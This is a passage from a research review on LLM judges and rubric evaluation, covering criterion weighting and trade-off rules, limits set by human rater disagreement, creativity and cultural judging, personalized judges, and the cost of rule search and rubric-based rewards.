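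Other judges seem to give some criteria much more weight than the rest. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges rated responses on five criteria as well as overall. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while the conciseness scores correlated only weakly. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated weights from judges' verdicts and found that Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and that Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These estimates are uncertain because the criteria overlap, and a judge's overall impression can influence its style score.

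Buyl and colleagues compared models' priorities with those of human annotators by checking which principle each sided with when two conflicted. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 ranked 16% to 53% of principle pairs in the opposite order from the annotators, depending on the model and dataset. Random rankings would differ on about half. The human judgments were themselves noisy. In one dataset, when the principles agreed on which response was better, annotators chose the other one 29% of the time.

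If a rubric leaves the judge to decide which criterion matters more, replacing the judge with another model can change the standard, even though the written criteria stay the same.

### The right rule with someone else's scores

A trade-off rule doesn't guarantee agreement with people, because people may also disagree about the scores on each criterion. Pan and colleagues tested this without an LLM, using MultiPref, a dataset in which four people separately compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also said which was better overall.

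A program applied the strict Pareto rule to a rater's own criterion scores, then to the average of the other three raters' scores, and compared each result with that rater's overall choice. In 2,707 cases, both versions produced a winner and the rater had an overall preference. The winner differed from the rater's choice in 16 of these cases (0.6%) using the rater's own scores, and in 780 (28.8%) using the other raters' averages.

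On 2,175 cases, scores from just one other rater gave an error rate of 29.9%, compared with 0.6% for the rater's own scores, so averaging wasn't the cause.

The 0.6% probably overstates how well criteria explain people's choices. Each rater gave both the criterion scores and the overall choice, so a general preference for one response could have influenced both. The 28.8% is harder to dismiss, but raters may have either understood the criteria differently or applied them carelessly.

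LLM judges have the same difficulty. In 23 of the MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed about which response was better on each criterion, and the criteria favored different responses. GPT-6.1-sol should have left these pairs undecided under the strict Pareto rule, but it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. In those 16 trials, it applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but the scores showed no conflict between the criteria.

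These pairs also give direct evidence, though from a small sample, that raters can score responses the same on every criterion and still prefer different ones because they weigh the criteria differently. In 7 of the 23 pairs, raters disagreed on which response was better overall. In 4 of those 7, raters with opposite preferences had given identical scores on every criterion. This never happened in the 50 comparable pairs without a conflict.

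### What a partial trade-off rule gains and costs

An evaluator who can't justify exact weights may still be able to set limits on them. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset that Petrova, Gordon and Blindow collected from 23,404 people in the US and UK (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). Participants chatted with two anonymous models side by side on a topic of their choice. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety, and picked an overall winner. They could call a tie on any of these, and did so 65% of the time for trust and safety but only 10% of the time for the overall winner.

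One partial rule gives each of the four criteria between 20% and 40% of the total weight. Suppose a model wins three criteria and loses one. Its worst case is that the lost criterion has the maximum weight:

0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.20

The lead is still positive, so the rule supports that model. If it wins two, loses one and ties one, its worst-case lead is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0, so the rule supports no winner.

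A more cautious version of the rule allows trust and safety up to 55% of the weight. A model that loses only on trust and safety could then trail by 0.10 (0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10), so it no longer wins under the rule.

The table compares these rules with strict Pareto and with equal weights on 30,425 comparisons. A decision counts as wrong if the participant preferred the other model, and the error rates leave out comparisons that participants called ties. The last column covers only the decisions that each rule makes where strict Pareto makes none.

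| Rule | Comparisons decided | Wrong, all decisions | Wrong, added decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Pareto | 78.0% | 0.9% | – |
| Trust and safety up to 55% | 79.7% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Each criterion 20% to 40% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% | 10.7% |

The 20%-to-40% rule decided 756 more comparisons than strict Pareto, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. These added decisions were wrong about four times as often as strict Pareto's, but there were too few of them to raise the overall error rate much. Equal weights decided many more comparisons and still matched the participant's choice in almost nine out of ten of the added ones. All of these figures use participants' own criterion scores, and the MultiPref results suggest that a judge's scores would produce more errors.

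Another option is to infer the limits from a person's past choices. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier conflicts and kept only the weightings that fitted the rater's choices. This added 110 decisions. The rater had a preference in 106 of those cases, and 16 of the 106 decisions (15%) were wrong. For two raters, no weighting fitted all their choices.

### When someone has to choose

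"Underdetermined" is an awkward answer for a program that must show a user one response. A judge that avoids choosing can also leave useful information unused. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of judging the same 7,000 pairs of responses. Having the judge compare the responses directly, instead of scoring them separately, reduced ties from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9% and raised its effective accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%.

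Those ties, however, occurred because the judge used only about 20 different scores, so many pairs tied even though it could tell the responses apart. Forcing a choice recovered those distinctions. In the travel example, the scores are already exact, so forcing a choice only adds an assumption about what matters. Real cases can involve both problems, since pass-or-fail criteria don't record by how much a response won.

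Training also needs a single number for each response, and how that number is produced affects what the model learns. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares two rewards for training a medical model. One is a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts on separate criteria, and the other is one overall score that the judge gives based on the whole rubric. After 200 training steps, the model trained with the weighted sum scored higher on HealthBench Hard, 56.2 compared with 50.5, but its answers had grown to about twice the length. Adjusted for length, its score was only 3.8, compared with 31.9 for the model trained with the overall score. The developers chose the overall score, which leaves the judge to weigh the criteria against each other.

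A partial rule can help decide which verdicts to check when there is time for human review. On HUMAINE, equal weights produced 26,710 verdicts, and the 20%-to-40% rule didn't support 2,222 (8%) of them. Those 2,222 included 54% of the verdicts where equal weights picked the wrong model.

### Are equal weights a reasonable default?

Meng and Mao's search gives its sub-rules equal weight when it averages their scores. Pan and colleagues accept equal weights as a way to resolve conflicts, as long as the evaluator declares them as an added assumption. The HUMAINE results support using equal weights when a decision is necessary.

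More elaborate weights are not reliably better. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's scores fixed, changed only the method for combining the scores, and found that no method gave consistent gains. Experts' weights can also be poor. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was 0.195. In 10 of 48 rubrics it was negative, so criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to get more weight.

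Still, the result under equal weights depends on how the author divides up the criteria. In the travel example, each response meets two criteria, so they tie. If the author merged "selects one option" and "uses at most 12 words" into a single criterion, A would win two to one. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a response wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria, although the other response is more informative.

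Equal weights also don't give criteria equal influence when the judge uses graded scores. Suppose a judge's scores on one criterion average 0.9 for responses that meet it and 0.1 for those that don't, while the averages on another are 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the first criterion then adds 0.8 to the total on average, four times the 0.2 added by meeting the second.

Correcting this imbalance can make rankings less accurate. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the true answers to rescale Mistral-7B's scores so that every criterion had the same average effect. The share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because rescaling magnifies the noise in the scores for criteria on which the judge barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

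Some priorities can't be expressed as a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up for it by meeting easier ones. If a dangerous medical answer should lose no matter how clear and polite it is, the rubric needs a veto. Pan and colleagues' test doesn't cover vetoes, because it assumes that strength on one criterion can compensate for weakness on another.

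Benchmark designers can state a trade-off rule without proving that it is the right one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built financial spreadsheets, combines 129 criteria using four levels of importance and a fixed weight for each category. Its documentation includes the formula, the category weights, and an acknowledgment that the constants "were set by judgment".

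## Tasks on which competent raters disagree

Meng and Mao acknowledge that their method may fail when raters don't follow a unified set of rules, but they don't test this. The evidence must come from other studies, especially those that kept several people's ratings of the same text.

### How disagreement limits any judge

Suppose 60% of readers prefer one story and 40% prefer another. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, and no judge that gives every reader the same verdict can do better. Two randomly chosen readers agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Good criteria can help a judge find the majority view, but they can't raise the 60% limit on its agreement with individual readers.

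Measured accuracy also depends on how a benchmark turns votes into a label. If 60% of readers prefer one response in each pair and three people vote, their majority matches the majority of all readers with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. A judge that always picked the response most readers prefer would therefore score only about 65%. The table gives the same calculation for other splits.

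| Readers on the majority side | Ideal judge agrees with one reader | Two readers agree | Ideal judge agrees with a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 97% |

Averaging scores can hide disagreement between raters. If half the raters give an essay a 2 and the other half give it a 5, the single score with the smallest squared error is the average, 3.5, which is 1.5 points away from every rater's score. If the dataset keeps only the average, a judge that answers 3.5 looks perfect. Using mean absolute error against the individual scores doesn't help either, because the error is 1.5 points for every answer from 2 to 5.

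A judge's correlation with human ratings is limited to the square root of the ratings' reliability. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.25 and their errors are unrelated, a judge that scored every text's quality perfectly would correlate with either rater at √0.25 = 0.5.

### Taste, policy and vague wording

Two teachers may give a student's letter to a newspaper different marks for style because their tastes differ, for example if one enjoys the jokes and the other finds them distracting. They may instead follow different policies or cultural norms, for example if only one of their schools accepts informal language. Or the rubric may be vague, so that one teacher takes "well developed" to mean long and the other takes it to mean detailed.

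Better criteria can remove only the disagreement that comes from vague wording. If two teachers agree once "well developed" is defined more clearly, they never had different standards. When policies differ, a rubric can specify which one the judge should apply, but teachers at a school with another policy will still disagree with the result. The judge also has to follow the stated policy, which safety judges often failed to do when researchers altered the definition of "unsafe". When tastes differ, a more detailed rubric only describes one person's taste more precisely.

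Ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to raters' standards. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate real differences in interpretation from inattention and from the effect of making raters choose one answer when they consider several reasonable. Simple checks can help tell the causes apart. If raters contradict their own earlier ratings of the same text, part of the spread comes from carelessness, and if the spread shrinks after someone clarifies the criterion, part of it came from the wording.

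### Brevity and causal accuracy

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) collected enough ratings to measure how close LLM judges come to the highest possible agreement with human raters. Twelve people with a software background judged the same 24 explanations of why a program had failed. They marked each one pass or fail on whether it identified the problem, explained the causal chain clearly, suggested usable next steps, and was brief. Three LLM judges (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) applied the same four criteria.

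The "best possible" column in the table is the share of raters on the majority side for each explanation, averaged across explanations. No judge could agree with individual raters more often than that.

| Criterion | Passes given by people | Best possible agreement | Judges' average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| Clear causal chain | 78.1% | 78.1% | 74.3% |
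| Usable next steps | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Brevity | 58.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% |

The judges agreed with people much less on brevity than on whether an explanation identified the problem, mostly because people disagreed more with each other about brevity. The 12 people were never unanimous about whether an explanation was brief enough, so even a judge that always matched the majority would have reached only 66.7% agreement. The judges were about 9 points below this limit on brevity and 3 to 5 points below the corresponding limits on the other criteria.

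The high figures for the other three criteria are weak evidence that the judges can tell a good causal explanation from a bad one. On all three, the share of passes equals the best possible agreement, which means that at least half the raters passed each explanation. A program that passed everything would have beaten the judges' average on all four criteria. The study is still good evidence that people disagree more about brevity than about the other criteria.

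A word limit would make brevity easy to judge consistently, but it would also impose a single standard on people who disagree about how long an explanation should be.

### Creativity scores

Studies of creativity report some of the lowest agreement between LLM judges and people. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on a narrow task, scoring the "contribution" of papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference from their introductions. One LLM's scores had a correlation of 0.159 with human reviewers' scores. The highest correlation for any model was 0.234, for GPT-4o.

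Disagreement among reviewers can't alone explain a correlation as low as 0.159. Under the square-root rule, an ideal judge would score that low only if the reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.025, which is almost pure noise. The judge also had less information than the reviewers, who had the whole paper. Lu and colleagues grouped the papers by soundness and presentation so that accepted and rejected ones would differ mainly in contribution, which removed some of the easier clues.

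The judges were also inconsistent in ways that differences in human taste don't explain. On a set of practical problems, they gave contradictory verdicts about 20% of the time when asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional. When the same judge assessed the same item three times, its results were consistent in only 40% of cases.

Another of Lu and colleagues' results probably makes the judge look worse than it is. They had it rate 150 film plots written by people, which they counted as creative, and 150 written by language models, which they counted as uncreative. They treated the judge's verdict as "creative" only if it gave a plot at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. By this test, the judge was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

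Only 3 of the 300 plots met the threshold, and people had written all 3, so the threshold was much too strict. The judge's ratings averaged 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the others, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the judge would rate the human plot higher in about three out of four random pairs of one human plot and one other plot. Human annotators picked the "creative" item at a similar rate, 73%, in a check of Lu and colleagues' datasets. But the judge's average ratings for accepted and rejected research papers were almost identical, at 2.84 and 2.85.

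### Can a judge learn taste in writing?

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests taste more directly with a new benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of model-written texts, including poems, fiction and advertisements. The developers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The developers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

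Fourteen general-purpose LLM judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. The best reached 68.7% on the English pairs, and reasoning models had no advantage. Four reward models that output a score without reasoning averaged 52.7%. That average is a little uncertain because two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

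A vote of two to one is weak evidence of a shared preference. If readers in general split 60–40 on every pair, even an ideal judge would match the vote on only 65% of pairs. But one judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, reached 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones. For a judge to reach 82%, readers would have to split by about 73–27 or more, unless its choices happened to match the tastes of the four English annotators. The other judges' low scores are therefore mostly due to their own errors, at least in English.

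The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* attributes the 81.8% to reward models that reason before they choose. But two other versions of RM-R1 also reason, and they scored between 50% and 63%. The developers trained the version that scored 81.8% to write a rubric for each chat request, while the other two normally just reason and choose. This suggests that written criteria can help even with creative writing, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics because the versions also started from different models.

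A larger study found that readers' tastes are partly predictable. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected short stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts and readers upvote the stories. They paired stories written for the same prompt and trained judges on 43,827 pairs to predict which story had more upvotes. On 2,480 newer pairs, the best trained judges were right 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training, reached 73%, and small open models reached 56% to 60%.

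Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often. A small judge trained on a much larger set without the correction for age levelled off at 65%. Without the correction for length, it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Faulty labels can therefore explain part of what looks like unpredictable taste.

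When Fein and colleagues used explanations from GPT-4.1 to train a judge to explain its choice first, accuracy fell to 72%. This result also conflicts with the idea that judging taste requires written reasoning.

The 78% measures how well a judge predicts a crowd's preference, which is easier than predicting one reader's. If 101 people voted on a pair that splits readers 60–40, their majority would match the majority of all readers about 98% of the time. A judge could then score almost perfectly on such pairs while disagreeing with 40% of readers. In LitBench, a story can count as better with 14 upvotes against 10, so many readers may well have preferred the other story.

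For a popular fiction site, the crowd's preference may be what matters. Some developers also use shared taste in training. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a model to write better by rewarding it according to rubrics aligned with human experts. This approach depends on the experts sharing enough of a standard for the model to learn.

### Cultural knowledge and safety policy

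A judge can fail on a cultural criterion because people from different communities apply it differently, or because the judge lacks knowledge that everyone in the community has. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) mostly measures the lack of knowledge. Native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, with a weighted rubric for each, and graded 302 language-model answers. Five LLM judges then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

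All five judges were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4, the most accurate overall, differed from the experts by 12.2 points on cultural questions and 8.2 on linguistic ones.

One Iraqi question asks for the everyday names of the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes. The rubric includes the names, which come from the notes' red and green colours, so a judge can check them without knowing anything about Iraq. Another criterion requires authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, which a judge can't assess without knowing how an Iraqi would speak. Abdoli and colleagues identify such implicit criteria as the main point of failure. Rubric writers can partly fix this by stating the missing facts, but they can't write down everything a native speaker would notice.

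Only one expert graded each answer, so the study can't show how often native speakers disagree. Standards seem to have varied, since the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones in both the criteria they wrote and how they applied them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67% on Egyptian cultural questions and 17% on Iraqi ones, and some of that difference may come from the graders.

LLM judges can also disagree about policy. In Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges assessed answers to requests, including some for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A written policy could settle whether it should, provided the judges followed the policy.

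The judges also rated the same answers in six languages and were least consistent on cultural sensitivity. On the advice requests, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same verdict across languages 96% of the time, but its agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This can happen when a judge gives almost every answer the same verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human ratings, so the inconsistency may come entirely from the judges rather than from real disagreement about what is culturally sensitive.

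### When the total hides the disagreement

Raters can give fairly consistent total scores even if they disagree about some of a rubric's criteria. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines a Korean study in which three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored 6 student essays and 24 model-written ones on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The study used no LLM judge.

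The model-written essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4. Two formal criteria, correct spelling and a suitable register, accounted for 45% of this gap. All three readers gave every model-written essay full marks for spelling. The student essays averaged highest on creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied for highest on creative expression.

The readers also barely agreed on these three criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between individual readers was between 0.09 and 0.19, compared with 0.61 for the total score. Readers agreed more on the total partly because the rubric gives many points to things that are easy to agree on. Half of its points are for expression, whereas the official framework the readers consulted gives expression 10 points out of 45.

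The sample is too small to compare student and model writing in general, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. Still, the example suggests a risk for learned scoring rules. A search that rewards agreement with the total score tends towards uniform rules, so it would probably favour the formal criteria and drop the ones on which the students did best.

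People can also accept a set of criteria and still disagree about the verdict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine-learning experts compared research plans that a model wrote before and after training. Three experts assessed the plans for each of 100 research goals. The experts rated 84% of the items in the model-written rubrics as necessary for a good plan, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. But all three experts agreed on the better plan for only 33 goals, favoring the trained model's plan for 31 and the original model's for 2.

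This is about what would happen if each expert had picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time regardless of the goal. All three experts would then choose it for 0.7³ = 34% of goals and reject it for 0.3³ = 3%. Unless many experts gave the two plans equal scores, they agreed that the trained model was better in general but hardly agreed on which goals it was better for.

A jury of three LLMs had a kappa of 0.297 with the experts' consensus. This low kappa is weak evidence that the jury judged badly, because the experts agreed little with each other on individual plans. Goel and colleagues describe comparing individual plans as quite subjective, and rely on results averaged over many goals.

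### Fitting a judge to one rater

If raters differ consistently, using a separate judge for each of them can overcome the limit on a common judge. For example, if raters split 60–40 because they belong to two groups with stable tastes, a common judge can agree with at most 60% of them, while one judge per group could in principle agree with everyone. Separate judges wouldn't help if the split came from carelessness, because there would be no stable preferences to learn.

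A judge personalized to one rater may need to learn how that rater scores each criterion, as well as how they weigh the criteria. In the MultiPref data, replacing a rater's own criterion scores with other people's led to the wrong overall winner in 29% of cases.

Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, trained judges to imitate individual experts. Their data consist of 48 stories, each with verdicts from three experts on five yes-or-no questions about creativity, such as whether the story's form is original. That makes 720 verdicts, each with a written explanation. The baseline was a Qwen model that they fine-tuned to predict the verdict from the story, the question and the expert's identity. The new judge also receives what they call a curiosity score:

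score = f(story, question, explanation) − f(story, question, expert)

Here f measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes". Suppose f is 0.5 given only the expert's identity, and −1.5 given the expert's comment that the plot is a cliché. The curiosity score is then −2, which suggests that the expert answered "no".

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the curiosity score raised kappa from 0.168 to 0.429. For three smaller models, kappa rose by 0.23 to 0.25. When training left out the question about original thought, kappa on that question was 0.514 with the curiosity score and 0.237 without it. GPT-5, given one earlier example from the same expert, had an F1 score of 0.35, compared with 0.64 for the new 7B judge.

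The baseline also knew which expert it was imitating, so these gains don't measure the benefit of personalization. The new judge additionally had a score whose formula uses the expert's explanation of the verdict it has to predict. If it had that explanation during testing, it could partly infer the answer from it. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues describe the story and the question as the inputs at that stage, so it is unclear what replaces the explanation. They also split the data by verdict, apparently without keeping all the verdicts on one story together, so a judge may have learned from other experts' opinions of a story it was tested on.

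Meng and Mao's search could provide a clearer test. Researchers could use it to learn one rule from each rater's scores and another from the average of all raters' scores, then check which better predicts that rater's scores on new texts. If the personal rules predicted better, the raters would have stable differences in standards. If the common rule did, the disagreement might be mostly noise, or each rater might have graded too few texts. The search used 200 graded texts per dataset, so each rater would need to grade roughly that many.

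### Predicting the spread of ratings

A judge can also predict how people's ratings will be distributed. If half the raters give an essay a 2 and half give it a 5, the ideal output is a 50% chance of each score. Unlike a single score of 3.5, this shows that the raters split into two groups. Researchers can then measure how far the predicted distribution is from the real one.

The distribution of labels from running the same judge many times doesn't reliably reproduce human disagreement. Porbeck and colleagues had each judge label every explanation 12 times, matching the number of human raters. On brevity, the most common label for an explanation accounted for an average of 95% of a judge's labels, compared with 67% of the human raters' labels. They set the models to give the least random output where possible, so other settings might produce more variety, though not necessarily the same variety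 as among people.

Human ratings can also misrepresent the spread of opinion if people have to choose one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Suppose 20% of raters think a comment is clearly toxic, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 50% consider both answers reasonable. If most of the undecided raters say "yes" when forced to choose, say 80% of them, the recorded share of "yes" answers is

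0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.60

If only 20% of them say "yes", the share is 30%. With a 50% cut-off, the comment counts as toxic in one case and harmless in the other, even though people's opinions are the same in both.

Guerdan and colleagues write the general relationship as

O = F(Eθ)

θ is the share of raters who would consistently choose each response set if they were careful. E describes how mistakes change those sets, and F describes how people pick one answer from a set. The result, O, is the distribution of forced answers that most datasets record. A judge can share people's opinions (θ) but resolve unclear cases differently (F), and so appear less accurate than it is. The model assumes that, for a given text, all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve unclear cases in the same way, which is a considerable simplification.

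In a practical test, five commercial LLMs rated toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The judge that looked best under the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. This difference comes from choosing better among existing judges, so it doesn't show how much a judge would improve if developers trained it to predict the spread of raters' answers.

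Response sets can also show whether clearer wording might reduce disagreement. When raters must choose one answer, a 50–50 split can mean that every rater finds both answers reasonable, or that half accept only "yes" and half accept only "no". In the first case, the criterion may be too vague, and a clearer one could increase agreement. In the second, more precise wording is unlikely to help, and the evaluator has to choose one group's standard or report both.

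## What rule search, rewards and judging cost

A learned scoring rule takes computation to find, to train a judge to apply, and to use on each text. The first two steps happen once, and the training is optional. Meng and Mao acknowledge that both their search and their reinforcement learning take a lot of computation, but they don't report how many model calls the search made, how many tokens it used or how long it ran. Their description of the method is still detailed enough for a rough estimate.

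### Finding the rules

Most of the search's computation goes into calculating rewards. Choosing a branch of the tree and averaging existing scores each take one line of arithmetic. But to calculate the reward for a rule with a new sub-rule, the program has to call a language model 200 times, once to score each of the 200 graded texts under that sub-rule.

For essays, the pool has ten aspects. If each has three versions of its guideline (original, stricter and more lenient), the search needs at most

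10 × 3 × 200 = 6,000

scoring calls, because the program stores each score and reuses it. The same count gives 4,800 calls for paper recommendations, 4,200 for product reviews and 2,400 for summaries. Writing the guidelines adds only about 20 calls per task.

Without stored scores, the program would need 6 × 200 = 1,200 calls each time it reached a rule with six sub-rules. Five such rules would use as many calls as the whole search does with storage. Scoring all 847 combinations of the original essay guidelines would take 764,000 calls without storage, but only 2,000 with it.

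The figure of 6,000 calls holds if each call scores one essay under one sub-rule, and if the model writes each stricter or more lenient guideline once and reuses it throughout the tree. The learned rules contain only the original, stricter and more lenient versions, but Meng and Mao don't say whether different branches share the same rewrite. If the model writes new wording each time, the old scores for that aspect can't be reused, and 500 rewrites would take 100,000 calls.

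If branches do share rewrites, the tree search is hardly necessary. Ten aspects with three versions each, taken up to six at a time, make 235,011 possible essay rules, and an ordinary computer could compute the reward for each from the 6,000 stored scores. Tree search could then save only the calls for versions it never tried. With so many rules and only 200 essays, the top rule's score would probably be partly luck, so the rule would need to be checked on other graded essays.

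*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports what three inexpensive LLM judges cost in September 2026. They scored essays by learners of English, averaging 428 words, on one criterion at a time. A single score cost about 0.045 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.12 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.61 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those prices, 6,000 calls would cost about $2.70, $7.30 and $37, respectively, and 100,000 calls would cost $45 with Luna and $611 with Gemini.

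The 200 human scores are likely to cost more than the search. If a teacher takes five minutes per essay and earns $30 an hour, grading 200 essays takes almost 17 hours and costs $500. The grading time and wage are assumptions, but the model calls would be cheaper than the grading under most realistic values.

Human time is also the main obstacle to learning a separate rule for each rater. The model's score for an essay under a given sub-rule doesn't depend on who else graded the essay, so if twelve raters all grade the same 200 essays, the program can use the same 6,000 stored scores to find a rule for each rater. But the raters would need 200 hours in total to grade them.

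### Training the judge

Computing the reward for RuAE, Meng and Mao's trained judge, takes only two subtractions and a comparison, using existing human scores. Most of the computation goes into generating the analyses to reward. The model writes several long ones for every pair of texts, one token at a time, and the training program then updates the model on them.

Meng and Mao allowed up to 2,048 tokens per answer and made one pass through the training data on five A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They don't report the training time, the number of pairs or the number of answers per pair, so the total cost is unknown. If each of the 2,382 training essays appeared in one pair and the model wrote eight answers per pair, it would write 9,528 answers, or up to 19.5 million tokens. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, each day of training would cost $240.

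When there are no human scores, an LLM judge can supply the reward, but judging every answer costs money. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for grading texts with rubrics and LLM judges, and uses it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complicated instructions. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers by criteria that experts had written for each prompt. Training took 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Judging these 12,800 answers cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent each.

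The second half of this training made results worse. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Even the early gain is uncertain, because when Rao and Callison-Burch generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the improvement at step 25 was only 0.023, which could be chance.

### One call per text or one per criterion

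A rubric adds little to the cost of a prompt. Six guidelines of 60 words each are roughly 480 tokens. At Luna's price of $0.20 per million input tokens, adding them to the prompts for 1,000 essays costs about 10 cents. The number of calls and the length of the judge's answers affect the total cost much more.

Autorubric makes a separate call for each criterion and each judge, so three judges applying six criteria make 18 calls per text. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to evaluate three AI research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with 931 yes-or-no criteria. Two judges checked every criterion for every system, which produced 5,586 verdicts and cost $130. If each judge had checked all of a report's criteria in one call, the evaluation would have taken 390 calls.

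Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for $112 of that bill and Gemini 3 Flash for $18. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but only Sonnet's verdicts showed a statistically significant difference between the top two. The judges' verdicts differed on 21.5% of the individual criteria. The cheaper judge may therefore be good enough for an overall ranking but less reliable for identifying which criteria a system fails.

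*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by the same two researchers, measures the gain from separate calls. Three LLM judges gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for the whole rubric. The texts came from seven benchmarks with human labels, including chemistry answers, medical advice, learner essays and chatbot conversations. Accuracy here is the share of verdicts that exactly match the human label.

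| Judge | Cost, separate calls | Cost, one call per text | Accuracy change with one call | Change without the essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | +1.4 points | −0.7 points |

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests as single calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the bill was for the judges' reasoning and explanations, which they produce for every criterion either way. Two of the providers also charged less for instructions repeated at the start of each prompt. Without that discount, separate calls to Luna would have cost 2.4 times as much as single calls. DeepSeek's figures are less reliable because the two runs went through different hosting companies at different prices.

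Separate calls did not improve accuracy overall. On the learner essays, Luna and Gemini were each about 6 points more accurate when given the whole rubric at once. Separate calls were more accurate in two cases, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies, though the evidence for these differences is weaker. The other 23 comparisons showed no clear difference.

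This is a little surprising, because Sunkavalli found that separate calls reduced the halo effect in essay scoring. But more independent sub-scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Human scores for different aspects of an essay are strongly correlated, so a judge that lets one aspect influence another may match human raters more closely. A rule search still needs separate calls to reuse its stored scores.

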